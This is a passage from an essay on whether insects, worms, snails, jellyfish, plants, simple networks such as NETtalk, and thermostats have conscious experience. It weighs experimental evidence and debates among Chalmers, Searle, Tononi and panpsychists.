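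The first premise of the 2016 argument is weaker than the second. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes Merker's account of the week he spent in 2004 with five children with hydranencephaly and their families. He recorded four hours of video and formed the impression that the children were conscious. Key, Zalucki and Brown object in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) that he did not analyse scans of these children's brains or test their senses systematically.

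Two other children had even less brain tissue above the brainstem than is usual in such cases. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes AG, a boy of six who regularly turned his head and eyes towards sounds although he had no cerebral hemispheres. HE, a girl of two, couldn't locate spots of light but regularly followed a face with her eyes and head. Their brainstems clearly processed sights and sounds. But these responses, like those of the children Merker met, may have been unconscious.

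Barron and Klein also cited brain scans of people waking from anaesthesia, in whom midbrain structures became active again. Birch points out that part of the cortex did too. The researchers treated opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, but unconscious people sometimes obey simple commands.

Key and colleagues add that if visual experience depended on the superior colliculus, removing it should make an animal blind. In rodents and monkeys, removing it has only modest effects on vision, whereas people who lose their primary visual cortex go blind. This is good evidence that human vision requires the cortex, but weaker evidence about insects, since a frog's midbrain performs many of the functions that a monkey's cortex does. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, only a minority of researchers accept the brainstem theory. Most think that the upper brainstem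 enables experience without producing it, much as a power supply enables a radio to play. The evidence doesn't exclude Merker's view, but it also gives us little reason to be confident about flies.

### Does a fly's brain monitor itself?

Key and colleagues use the human cortex as a guide to what a brain must compute for an animal to have experiences, and then ask whether a fly's brain has the wiring to compute it. They don't claim that every animal needs a cortex to have experiences.

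Suppose someone stubs a toe. Signals from the toe pass through a circuit that processes them in several stages and produces a response. Key and colleagues think that for the person to feel anything, the brain must also have information about this processing. A second circuit therefore has to receive a copy of the signals and predict what the first will do. A comparator subtracts the prediction from what the first circuit actually does and sends back the error to improve the next prediction. A third circuit then predicts the output of the second, using information from the rest of the brain. They call the predicting circuits "forward models".

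Key and colleagues looked in the fly for a region that lies outside the stream of signals, receives a full copy of it and predicts its output, and they found none. When something harmful touches a fly larva, it rolls away like a corkscrew, and circuits in its nerve cord are enough to produce the movement. In adults, signals about harm do reach several parts of the brain, including the fan-shaped body, which is part of the central complex. When researchers activated certain neurons there with light, flies avoided a place as if it were harmful, and when they inhibited the neurons, flies were less likely to avoid an electric shock.

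They also argue that the fan-shaped body controls movement and doesn't produce pain. It helps a fly avoid an odour it has learned to associate with a shock, even when there is no shock, and people in a similar experiment don't feel pain at the warning signal. But people who expect a shock are often afraid of it, so the argument gives some reason to doubt that these neurons produce pain but none to doubt that they produce something like fear.

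A larger difficulty is the requirement itself. Key and colleagues base it on the human brain, where damage to the relevant circuits disrupts pain, but the human way may not be the only way, as with Branding's corkscrews. They also say that even both forward models together would not make a state conscious, and they don't try to explain what else is needed. This makes it hard to judge whether the models are necessary for experience or only part of how people come to have it. Fly larvae provide a partial counterexample, since some of their dopamine neurons compare expected harm with actual harm. Key and colleagues discount this because the comparison happens within the learning circuit and not in a separate monitor. That difference may matter, but they need to show why.

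They present their conclusion as provisional and accept that their knowledge of the insect brain may be incomplete. The full wiring diagram appeared three years later, so researchers can now search more thoroughly for the missing circuits. That search could show that flies have these circuits, but if it doesn't, we will still have to decide whether experience requires them.

Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to study insect experience scientifically. Researchers can ask people what they experience, or use indirect measures, such as eye movements or patterns of brain activity, once they have compared these with what people report. Nobody can make this comparison in insects, and their brains are too different from ours to assume that the same measures apply.

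Overgaard thinks current theories can't settle the matter either, because they give opposite answers. If experience requires particular structures found in the human brain, insects probably don't have it. If it only requires information to be available to other cognitive systems, as in the original workspace theory, insects could have it, since bees and flies seem to have attention and working memory. Overgaard himself thinks experience consists of information available for action, whatever kind of brain makes it available, and that insects therefore very probably have it. He concludes that trying to answer the question just by studying insects is hopeless.

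No experiment on a fly can reveal its experience directly, but experiments can show which theories' conditions a fly meets. If flies could not attend to anything or remember anything for even a few seconds, several theories that are now compatible with flies having experience would no longer be. So experiments can change how probable we think it is that flies have experience, provided that we don't treat them as measurements of experience.

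### Attention and trace conditioning

*Visual Attention in Flies* describes a test in which researchers tether a fly so that it flies in place. Two black stripes, one on each side, suddenly move backwards at the same time. A device measures the fly's turning force, which shows which stripe it is responding to. The fly responds to one stripe in about a third of trials, to the other in another third, and to neither in the rest. Since the display is the same every time, something inside the fly must cause the difference. The researchers think the fly has a focus of attention that it can move between parts of its visual field.

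Bees also seem to use what they know to direct their attention. Chittka and colleagues report that honeybees cannot learn to distinguish two camouflaged shapes even after long training. But if the bees first learn the same shapes without camouflage, they can then distinguish the camouflaged ones very accurately, as people can once someone has shown them what to look for.

Attention is probably useful to any animal with more in view than it can respond to, and it can operate without experience. In 1999 Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that a cue helped GY, the man with blindsight, respond faster to targets on his blind side that he said he wasn't aware of. Chittka and colleagues also describe rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the brains of flies attending to new objects, which resemble rhythms in people who are awake and attentive. They accept that this resemblance doesn't prove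 flies have experiences. The rhythms may reflect a common way of coordinating neurons, whether or not the animal feels anything.

Trace conditioning, or learning across a gap, should be better evidence, because in Clark and Squire's experiment only people who noticed the connection learned this way. In *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied it in flies in a virtual-reality arena while monitoring their brain activity. In delay conditioning, something unpleasant happened before a visual signal ended. In trace conditioning, it happened after the signal ended, so the fly's brain had to preserve some trace of the signal.

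Both kinds of learning involved neurons in the ellipsoid body, which is also part of the central complex. These neurons stayed active during the gap, and their activity faded more slowly with repeated training. Distracting the flies disrupted these effects. It also reduced the activity of dopamine cells, but only in trace conditioning.

In its announcement, KIBM (2022), a brain research institute at the University of California, San Diego, attributes attention, working memory and awareness to flies. The results support the claims about attention and working memory better than the claim about awareness. The effect of distraction resembles one in people, who can lose track of something they are keeping in mind when something else catches their attention. But a new signal might interfere with an old one whether or not the fly experiences anything. Nobody has shown that masking the signal would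 stop a fly from learning across a gap while leaving simpler learning intact, which is what Birch's method requires.

### Local and global surprises

Another test uses two kinds of surprise. The first, called a local oddball, occurs when someone hears the same note several times and then a different one. The brain responds to this change even when the person is unconscious. Comparing each note with the last is enough to detect it.

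A global oddball breaks a pattern that takes longer to learn. Suppose the person hears the sequence CCCA repeatedly. She comes to expect the A, even though it differs from the note before it. Then she hears CCCC. The last note is the same as the one before it, so it isn't surprising locally, but the sequence as a whole is unexpected. To detect this, her brain has to remember the pattern over several seconds.

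In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found that people who noticed the sequences had a late brain response to global oddballs. People who let their minds wander and didn't notice them lacked this response, as did patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. Most of these patients still responded to local oddballs.

According to Chittka and colleagues, researchers have so far tested fruit flies only with local oddballs, such as a flash of one colour after a series of flashes of another. The flies' brains respond, but so would the brain of an unconscious person. A response to global oddballs would be more impressive, because in people such a response seems to accompany awareness.

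Even that would leave room for doubt, because later studies found responses to global oddballs in some patients in a coma, so the link between these responses and awareness isn't perfect even in people. The test also seems to measure whether the subject notices a pattern. People whose minds wander still hear the notes, and a fly that couldn't learn a sequence of four flashes could still see each flash. So a positive result would make experience in flies somewhat more probable, but a negative result would be very weak evidence against it.

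### Fear, optimism and play

Fear in people lasts longer than the event that causes it, and repeated threats make it stronger. In 2015 William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues looked for these features in flies. They passed a shadow over hungry flies that were feeding, as if a predator were overhead. The flies left the food, and the more often the shadow passed, the longer they took to come back. A simple reflex would have ended soon after the shadow had passed.

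So a threat puts a fly into a lasting state. A signal that grows with each shadow and then slowly fades would explain both the build-up and the delay. The researchers described this state as defensive arousal without claiming that flies feel afraid, and LeDoux would be equally cautious about a rat that freezes. The experiment shows that some features of human fear don't require a mammalian brain, but whether the feeling of fear requires one remains open.

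Male flies that females have rejected drink more alcohol than males that have mated. In 2012 Galit Shohat-Ophir and colleagues linked this to the brain chemical neuropeptide F. Rejected males had less of it, and flies drank less when the researchers activated the cells that release it. A mechanism that keeps the chemical near its usual level could explain the drinking without misery. Such a mechanism doesn't show that the flies feel nothing, because human drinking also has a chemical explanation, but it makes the behaviour weaker evidence of feeling than it first seems.

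Some experiments test whether a recent event makes an insect more hopeful or more cautious. In one that Chittka and colleagues describe, bumblebees learned that a blue target came with sugar water and a green one did not. They flew straight to blue and hesitated over green, and their time to reach a turquoise target was in between. Bees that had just received an unexpected droplet of sugar water flew to the turquoise target sooner, as if they expected it to be good. This effect depended on dopamine.

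One objection is that the sugar simply made the bees more eager to fly or feed. Chittka and colleagues reply that this replaces one emotional explanation with another, because motivation is also a mental state. But "motivation" can mean no more than a readiness to act, which need not feel like anything.

Procenko, Read and Nityananda answered the objection better in 2024 by requiring bees to make a choice. One colour meant a large reward in one chamber, and another meant a small reward in a second. When the colour was in between, bees the researchers had physically stressed were less likely to choose the chamber with the large reward. A loss of energy wouldn't explain this, since the bees had to act either way. The results suggest that stress lowered the bees' expectations. Bad moods have a similar effect in people, but new information can also lower someone's expectations without changing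 their mood.

Bees also seem to play. In an experiment published in 2022, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk past small balls on their way to food. The bees didn't have to touch the balls, but all of them rolled some, and one did so 117 times. Bees lose interest in flowers without nectar after a few visits, but these bees kept returning to the balls. Young bees rolled them more than older ones did. Other bees found the balls only in a chamber of one colour, and later preferred a chamber of that colour even when it was empty.

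The preference for the colour shows that something about the balls was rewarding. Practice at handling objects could help a young bee when she starts foraging on flowers, so evolution might have made such practice rewarding. But this doesn't rule out enjoyment, since children enjoy play that is also useful practice.

In 2025 Tilman Triphan, Clara Ferreira and Wolf Huetteroth reported that some flies avoided the carousel, a small rotating disc, while others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. When two discs rotated alternately, some flies moved between them to follow the movement, so they probably weren't just stuck on the disc or attracted to that part of the arena. The researchers suggest that passive movement may help flies improve their predictions about their own bodies. It is harder to say whether the rides feel like anything to the flies.

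An animal can also work for something without enjoying it. The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", which makes an animal seek a reward, from "liking", its reaction when it gets one. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine don't look for food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In July 2026 a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* applied the distinction to bumblebees. The results of the experiments on optimism depended on dopamine, so they may be better evidence of wanting than of pleasure.

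Even evidence of liking would not settle whether bees feel pleasure. Rats still lick their lips when given sugar after surgeons cut the connections between the brainstem and the rest of the brain. A liking response can therefore occur without pleasure, unless Merker is right that the brainstem can support experience.

### Signs of pain

In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues argued that insects probably feel no pain. They pointed out that insects keep putting weight on a crushed leg, and that a locust may keep eating while a mantis eats it. A dog would do neither. These observations are still the best behavioural evidence against pain in insects, but they don't show that insects feel no injury. An insect might feel a burn but not a crushed leg, because its hard outer skeleton makes pressure injuries different from ours.

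A 2022 review by Matilda Gibbons, Birch, Chittka and others judged insects against eight criteria for pain. Four concern the nervous system, including whether the animal has receptors for harm and whether those receptors connect to brain regions that combine information. The other four concern behaviour, such as whether the animal protects an injury or seeks painkillers. Adult flies and cockroaches met six criteria, which the reviewers counted as strong evidence of pain. They considered the evidence for bees and crickets substantial. They found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, mainly because researchers have tested most species on only a few criteria.

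The score can seem more precise than it is. Any animal needs receptors for harm, and connections from them to the brain, to respond flexibly to injury, so these criteria may add little independent evidence to the behavioural ones. Flies also scored higher than bees, but this may only be because more people have studied flies, so it doesn't show that flies are more likely to feel pain.

Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between cool feeders and feeders heated to 55 degrees, each kind marked with its own colour. When both kinds offered the sweetest solution, the bees tended to avoid the heated ones. The less sugar the cool feeders contained, the more often the bees accepted the heat. They relied on the colours they had learned, so they were weighing a remembered harm against a remembered reward, which a leg reflex could not do. The bee's brain might still give heat a negative value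 without any pain, much as we might choose a cheaper ticket without being pained by the price of the other.

In another experiment, Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a hot probe. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. In 2026 researchers reported that crickets also groom a heated antenna. They tested 80 crickets, and the scorers didn't know which treatment each cricket had received. This matters because an observer who expects an animal to nurse its wound may count ambiguous movements as nursing.

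These results answer one of Eisemann's points, since at least some insects attend to the harmed part of the body. They are less decisive about pain. A headless frog wipes acid off its skin, so directing a movement at the right place doesn't require a brain, let alone experience. Grooming that continues for minutes is harder to explain as a reflex, but irritation in the antenna could keep triggering it.

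The sensitivity that flies develop after an injury has a similar weakness as evidence. In 2019 Thang Khuong and colleagues cut a leg off flies and found that, even after the wound had healed, the flies tried to escape from warmth that uninjured flies tolerated. The cause was a lasting loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, which is roughly the insect's spinal cord. People with chronic pain may have similar changes in their spinal cords. But the nerve cord can change in this way by itself, so we can't tell from the flies' behaviour whether their brains produce pain.

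### Why bees are poor stand-ins for flies

The ancestors of bees and flies separated more than 300 million years ago. The mushroom bodies are important for learning, and a honeybee has about 170,000 of their main neurons on each side of its brain, compared with about 2,000 in a fruit fly. It would therefore be unsurprising if bees could do things that flies can't.

Researchers have found ball-rolling and optimism after a treat in bees but not in flies. The experiments on trading heat for sugar, learning to see through camouflage, metacognition and the concept of sameness also used bees. Pessimism, however, seems to occur in both. In 2018 Amanda Deakin and colleagues found that shaken fruit flies, like shaken honeybees, treated an ambiguous odour more like one that had come with something bad.

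Flies and bees both have a central complex, and it has changed little during insect evolution, so if Klein and Barron are right about what it does, their argument applies to both. The argument from behaviour is harder to extend. Chittka and colleagues say that researchers should ideally find all the relevant abilities in a single species. At present the case for experience in insects combines evidence of play in bees, grooming in crickets and holding a signal in mind in flies, and it is possible that none of these insects has all the relevant abilities.

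### Could a robot do all this?

Many people who doubt that insects have experiences point out that an engineer could build a robot to do what insects do. The robot could favour one side of its visual field, avoid places where it was damaged and roll balls when it had nothing else to do. They argue that if we wouldn't say the robot feels anything, we shouldn't conclude from the same behaviour that a fly does.

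Chittka and colleagues reply that the argument applies to every animal. An engineer could also build a robot dog that yelps and limps, and nobody concludes from this that real dogs feel nothing. They add that engineering and evolution produce their results in different ways. A program can recognise faces, but this doesn't show that people recognise faces without consciously seeing them.

Both points are correct, and they refute the objection if it is meant to prove that insects have no experience. Insects also differ from robots in how they came to behave this way. An engineer can make a robot look as if it were in pain by copying the known signs of pain. A bee's behaviour evolved without anyone copying those signs, so when she nurses her antenna, we can at least rule out that somebody designed her to fool us.

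Chittka and colleagues also claim that nature has no room for creatures that merely pretend to meet the tests. But an insect without experience would really be finding food and avoiding danger, by unfelt processes, and there is no obvious reason why these should be more wasteful than felt ones. The rat's isolated spinal cord learns to avoid shocks, and no one regards that learning as pretence.

Their remaining argument is about what experience is for. People often say that emotions help us learn, avoid danger and seek good things. If insects do all this without feeling anything, it is unclear why people need feelings to do it. The argument has some force, but a sceptic can reply in two ways. These abilities may have evolved twice, once with experience and once without, just as wings evolved with feathers in birds and with skin in bats. Or experience may help people mainly with tasks that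 insects can't do, such as planning next month's journey.

The robot objection also matters more for flies than for dogs, where it barely weakens the case for experience. A real dog, unlike a robot dog, has a mammalian brain and shares ancestors with us that probably felt pain. A fly, unlike a robot, has neurons, uses dopamine and serotonin much as we do, and had to evolve ways of staying alive, but we don't know whether the ancestor we share with flies felt anything. The strength of the objection for flies therefore depends largely on how their behaviour comes about. If a short chain of cells produces it, as in the spinal cord, the comparison with a simple robot is fair. If it depends on the brain combining what the fly sees, remembers and needs, as the experiments on the central complex suggest, then the fact that a robot could do the same doesn't show that the fly feels nothing, because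 we would also have to ask whether a robot built that way would feel anything.

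## Worms, plants, networks and thermostats

A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, but many far simpler things also respond differently to different inputs. They include worms with a few hundred neurons, plants with none, and the thermostat in Chalmers's reply to Lloyd. Anyone who thinks a fly has experience just because it discriminates information and acts on it has to say whether the same is true of these simpler things and, if not, why not.

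### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them. The worms can learn to avoid the odour of harmful bacteria after becoming ill from eating them.

The worm also makes trade-offs. In 2016 Dipon Ghosh and colleagues put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which is dangerous because it draws water out of their bodies, and placed an attractive odour outside the ring. Hungry worms crossed the ring more readily than well-fed ones. The researchers traced this partly to a pair of neurons that release tyramine, a chemical that makes the worm's danger-sensing neurons more sensitive. Hunger weakens this signal. A change in the sensitivity of these neurons therefore explains much of the worm's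 choice, whereas a dog that pushes through a thorn hedge to reach food may be weighing pain against pleasure.

In 2015 Saul Kato and colleagues recorded much of the worm's brain at once and found that a large share of its neurons took part in the same cycle of activity, which matched commands to move forward, back up or turn. The worm therefore probably meets the looser standard for "global", which only requires information to reach most of a system. It barely meets the stricter standard, which requires the information to serve many different activities, because the worm has so few.

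Barron and Klein, who argued in 2016 that insects have experience, did not extend their argument to this worm. A hungry ant can return to a place where it once found food, while a hungry worm moves around more until it comes across some. They knew of no evidence that the worm can look for anything beyond what it currently senses. On their theory, it lacks the model of its surroundings that experience requires. This is one of the few proposals that give a definite reason to ascribe experience to flies but not to worms, though it depends on the assumption that experience requires such a model.

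### Garden snails

Schwitzgebel (2020) argues that "yes", "no" and "neither" are all defensible answers to his title question, *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* The common garden snail has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system and roughly 250,000 outside it, mostly in the upper pair of tentacles. Its eyes seem to detect only the brightness and direction of light, so it finds its way mainly by smell and touch.

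Snails can learn indirect associations. In one experiment they first smelled apple and pear together, then smelled pear while tasting carrot, which they like. Afterwards they also responded to apple as if food were coming, although apple had never been paired with carrot. Snails also balance hunger against sex, and they return to a home area to rest. During courtship, which takes hours, each snail may fire a sharp "love dart" at the other. A dart that hits causes at least mild damage and sometimes pierces a vital organ, but the courtship continues. A sceptic could compare this with the locust that keeps eating while a mantis eats it, though people also ignore some injuries when they are excited.

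The argument that simpler systems have experience starts with dogs. If a dog's experiences are as complex as its senses, a dog is unlikely to be the simplest creature with experience. The same goes for mice, lizards and honeybees, so the simplest experiences must belong to something simpler than these. A snail combines information from several senses and learns from it, so it may well not be the simplest creature with experience either.

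Schwitzgebel supports "no" with examples of things that react without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. A person in dreamless sleep turns over to get comfortable. The human gut has about half a billion neurons, and they can keep working when cut off from the brain. If those neurons feel nothing, a snail's 60,000 may not either. Higher-order theories also support "no", since they hold that experience requires a creature to represent its own mental states, which a snail is unlikely to do.

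"Neither" could be right for several reasons. The word "conscious" might not refer to any single property, or it might refer to one with borderline cases. A snail might also have several separate streams of experience, one for each of the main clumps of neurons around its gullet or for each tentacle, but none that belongs to the whole animal.

Schwitzgebel thinks theories don't settle which things have experience, because researchers need a rough idea of how widespread experience is before they can choose a theory. Researchers who feel sure that dogs have experience and protons don't, for example, reject any theory that implies otherwise. Ginsburg and Jablonka, who treat unlimited associative learning as the marker of experience, put land snails and slugs in a grey area, but someone who began by thinking that snails feel things would ask why the learning has to be unlimited.

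This is a good reason not to be confident about snails. But three answers can all be defensible without being equally probable, and evidence can shift the views of people who start with different assumptions, even if they still disagree. For example, if masking a smell stopped snails from learning indirect links but left simpler learning intact, nearly everyone would consider "yes" somewhat more likely.

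### Jellyfish that learn

Most or all of a snail's neurons are near its head or in its tentacles. Jellyfish have no central brain. The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is about the size of a fingernail and has 24 eyes on four small structures around its bell. Each structure contains about a thousand neurons and helps control swimming. It hunts among mangrove roots and has to use their contrast with the water to judge how close they are.

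In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put these jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The grey stripes looked like distant roots, so the jellyfish kept bumping into them. Within seven and a half minutes they stayed about 50 per cent further from the wall and hit it half as often.

The researchers then removed one of the four structures from a jellyfish and displayed moving grey bars in front of it. At first the structure did not respond. After the researchers had paired the bars with weak electric pulses, like the signals a collision would produce, the structure began to respond with the signals that make a jellyfish turn away.

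The jellyfish therefore learns, but a detached piece of it can learn the same thing. A rat's isolated spinal cord also learns, and there is little reason to think it feels anything. So this kind of learning gives only weak support to the idea that jellyfish feel. The lack of a central brain doesn't rule out feeling, because the four structures are connected and a jellyfish swims as one animal. But nobody has shown that it combines what it sees, needs and remembers, as a bee seems to. If jellyfish do have experience, it is also hard to say whether each animal would contain one subject or four.

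### Plants

A Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, which keeps it from closing on raindrops. If the prey keeps struggling, the plant counts further touches and makes digestive enzymes after about five. So it discriminates between stimuli, holds information briefly and acts on it.

Information can also spread through a whole plant: when a caterpillar bites one leaf, electrical and chemical signals reach distant leaves within minutes and trigger their defences. A plant can therefore fully meet Chalmers's condition by the looser of the two standards for "global". Either plants are serious candidates for experience or that standard is too weak. The second seems more likely, because hormones also spread information through most of the human body without anyone feeling it arrive.

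Some researchers claim that plants can learn by association. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes and used a fan to signal which arm light would come from. When they turned on the fan without the light, most trained seedlings grew towards where the light would have been. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and with measures to stop the experimenter's expectations from affecting the results, and found no evidence of learning.

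Ether stops a flytrap from closing until the vapour clears. Some people cite this as further evidence that plants are conscious, but anaesthetics interfere with membranes and signals in many kinds of cell, so this doesn't suggest that the flytrap has lost consciousness.

Having no neurons does not prove that plants have no experience, and people may overlook what plants do because they live so slowly. But experience would not help to explain any known plant behaviour. Dogs and bees at least make choices that seem to depend on how several things look and feel at once. Nothing comparable is known in a flytrap, which needs only a very simple mechanism to count to five.

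### From NETtalk to the thermostat

Lloyd's example, NETtalk, is simpler than any of these organisms. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built this network in the 1980s. It took in seven letters at a time and produced a pronunciation for the middle one. Activation passed from 203 input units through 80 intermediate units to 26 output units, which specified a sound for a speech synthesiser. The connections were random at the start, so its first output was babble. Each time it got a sound wrong, a training procedure slightly adjusted the connections, and it eventually got about 95 per cent of the sounds right in the text it was trained on. After training, the intermediate units responded in similar ways to letters that stood for similar sounds, and their responses to vowels formed a separate group from their responses to consonants.

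This grouping matters for what Lloyd called the coincidence condition, which requires a model of consciousness to have a structure that resembles the world as we experience it. *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* discusses this condition. NETtalk seems to meet it, because it distinguishes many of the sounds that English speakers hear as different.

Chalmers replied that a thermostat meets it too. We can interpret a thermostat as representing the temperature, and it captures the most important distinction in that area, between hot and cold. It lacks the overlapping patterns that Lloyd valued, but Chalmers thought a "superthermostat" with two units could provide them. He saw no need for this added complexity, since the aim was to find the simplest case.

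The reply is effective against the coincidence condition, which is far too easy to meet, but it does much less to show that a thermostat has experience. The distinctions a system makes may help us work out what its experience is like if it has any, but not whether it does. The bars on a weather chart also match the difference between hot and cold days, but the chart has no experience. Chalmers himself made a similar point when he said that such models take the existence of experience for granted.

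The simple cases compare as follows on the conditions that have come up most often:

| | Different states that affect what it does | Learns to connect events | Information available to the whole system | Unlimited associative learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Yes | Yes | Widely shared, but with few uses | No good evidence |
| Garden snail | Yes | Yes, including indirect links | Probably to a large extent | Doubtful |
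| Box jellyfish | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, with four centres | No good evidence |
| Plants | Yes | Disputed | Some signals spread widely | No good evidence |
| NETtalk | Yes, if producing sounds counts | Only during training, and only spellings and sounds | Only in a trivial sense | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Only in a trivial sense | No |

All six meet the first condition, so it doesn't distinguish them. The third condition is trivial for the two machines because each controls only one thing.

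### Where experience might wink out

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) took the thermostat more seriously. He was exploring the idea that experience accompanies information, meaning physical differences that affect something else. If so, his thermostat, which has three states (heating, cooling and doing nothing), would have three simple experiences. One might compare them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, but even that attributes too much to the thermostat, because a field of grey is spread out in space. Chalmers suggests imagining a bare "flash" of experience without any thought or concepts.

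His argument runs down a scale of complexity:

1. A mouse makes many perceptual distinctions, and its experience is probably about as rich as its perception.
2. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions, but still a good number.
3. If experience disappeared somewhere among these animals, it would either stop suddenly or fade away while perception stayed fairly rich.
4. A sudden stop seems unlikely, and a gradual fading would leave some animals with an inner life strangely out of step with what they can perceive.
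5. So it is more natural to suppose that experience gets simpler only as perception does, and reaches its simplest form in something like a thermostat.

Chalmers presents this as a reasonable possibility, not a proof. He adds that it would be odd if a single extra element made the difference between a system with no experience and one with experience. And if experience is a basic feature of the world, as he believes, he would expect to find it in many places, since mass and charge are also found in the simplest things.

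The fourth step is the weakest. Even people can perceive things without experiencing them, as masked arrows and (unless Phillips is right) blindsight show. If people can fail to experience so much of what their brains register, animals could experience an even smaller share, and a snail might experience nothing.

Chalmers replied that the information someone doesn't experience might belong to other subjects within the same brain, each with simple experiences that the person can't notice. Nobody can refute this by asking the person, but there is no independent evidence for these subjects, and the main reason for believing in them is that they save the theory. Chalmers himself found so many experiences in one head harder to accept than a little experience in a thermostat. He suggested that only certain kinds of information might come with experience, such as information that a system amplifies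 until it makes a large difference.

He is more convincing when he responds to some of the reasons people give for laughing at the idea that a thermostat has experience. People point out that anybody can build a thermostat without putting any experience in, but parents don't add experience as a separate ingredient when they have a child either. People also say that we understand exactly how a thermostat works and find no place in it for feelings, though the same might be true of a brain that we fully understood. Neither reason shows that thermostats feel nothing, but rejecting them doesn't give us any reason to think thermostats feel something.

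### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher who thought of consciousness as a biological process like digestion, reviewed Chalmers's book in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997). He called the view that everything is conscious absurd, and compared Chalmers to someone who calculates that 2 + 2 = 7 and concludes that perhaps it does.

Searle also argued that, since we know brains cause consciousness, anything else that causes it must have at least the same power to do so, just as a diesel engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He wrote that the thermostat on his wall doesn't have enough structure to be even a remote candidate. He also pointed out that "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object. One thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms up, another uses mercury, and a third could be a person paid to watch a thermometer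 and switch the furnace on and off. These have so little in common physically that nothing in thermostats as a class could produce experience.

Chalmers (1997), in *Response to Searle*, answered that the first argument is true but trivial, because any conscious system must have the power to produce consciousness. The question is which systems have that power, and claiming that a thermostat lacks the necessary structure assumes an answer. In a longer reply on his website, he added that if living things with nervous systems are the only ones we *know* to be conscious, that is a reason to be agnostic about the rest, not to deny that they are conscious.

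Chalmers also complained that Searle had misread him. He had explored two versions of the idea that information comes with experience, without choosing between them. If all information does, then thermostats have some experience, but if only some kinds do, they may not. He had also said in the book that the whole idea was more likely wrong than right.

Chalmers thinks that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He could reply to the second argument that a metal strip and a column of mercury can be organised alike. Searle's point therefore persuades only people who already think that the biology matters.

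So Chalmers is mostly right about the logic, but he shows only that nobody can strictly rule out a conscious thermostat at the start of inquiry, which is also true of a conscious teaspoon. This leaves open how likely a conscious thermostat is. Searle could reasonably consider it very improbable, since every clear case of experience involves a brain, as long as he did not mistake this for proof that thermostats lack experience.

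### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a more exact way to decide which simple systems have experience. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, starts with features he thinks every experience has, such as unity. Someone who sees a red ball, for example, doesn't experience its redness and its roundness separately. Tononi infers that whatever produces an experience must also be unified, meaning that its parts affect one another so much that the whole does something the parts would not do separately.

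The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). The full calculation is complicated, but the outline is simple:

1. Work out how much the present state of the system tells one about its own past and future states.
2. Imagine cutting the connections between two parts of the system, and work out how much of this is lost.
3. Try every possible cut and find the one that does the least damage. Φ is what is lost even then.

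Φ is zero if influence passes only one way between two parts, because a cut can then separate them without any loss of the relevant kind, and it is above zero if each part affects the other. Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi accepted in 2014 that a light detector made of two parts that affect each other would have a very small amount of experience. NETtalk would have none, despite its more than 300 units, because its activation passes only from input to output. For an ordinary thermostat, the answer depends on how its parts are connected. The theory therefore doesn't imply that everything has experience, or that cleverer systems have more of it. It also implies that a group has no experience of its own if its members have a higher Φ than the group does, so a crowd wouldn't feel anything beyond what each person in it feels.

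Tononi's theory has some support from human cases. People born without a cerebellum lack most of the usual neurons but still have experiences, which the theory can explain because the cerebellum's many separate circuits hardly affect one another. But other theories can explain this too, and the 2025 test of two theories in people did not examine whether simple devices have experience.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that he thought refuted the theory. It is a large network of simple logic gates, each of which only checks whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, a check engineers use to find errors in data. The result of each check depends on every bit included in it. Aaronson connected the gates so that any way of cutting the network in half would break a great many of these dependencies. Its Φ would then be large, and with enough gates it could exceed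 that of a human brain. The theory would therefore imply that a device that only checks sums is more conscious than a person.

Tononi accepted the result, and even agreed that a plain grid of gates could be highly conscious while doing nothing. He said that we should not trust our intuitions about unfamiliar systems over a theory that works for people. His position is consistent, and scientists have often had to give up beliefs that seemed obvious. But the evidence for the theory also includes intuitions about which things are conscious, such as the judgment that the cerebellum is a case it should explain. If a theory of weight implied that feathers were heavier than pianos, we would suspect that it described something other than weight. Schwitzgebel says much the same about Φ, which could be a valuable measure of how integrated a system is without being a measure of experience.

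Aaronson's example is a stronger objection than the two-part light detector, because faint experience in something very simple is hard to rule out. We can be much more confident that a grid of gates doesn't have more experience than a person.

### What panpsychists make of it

Panpsychists hold that experience, or something close to it, is present throughout the physical world, so they don't object when a theory implies that a simple device has some. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that experience could not arise from matter wholly without it, because that would be a miracle. Philip Goff adds that physics describes only what matter does, such as how an electron attracts and repels other things, and not what matter is in itself. He says our own experience is the only case where we know something of what matter is like from the inside. He thinks the oddness of conscious particles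 is no more evidence against them than the oddness of slow-running clocks is against relativity.

Physicists have measured the clocks, but nothing we could observe would be different if electrons had no experience. The case for panpsychism therefore depends on how well it fits our other beliefs. It appeals most to people who already think that no account of brain processes could explain experience.

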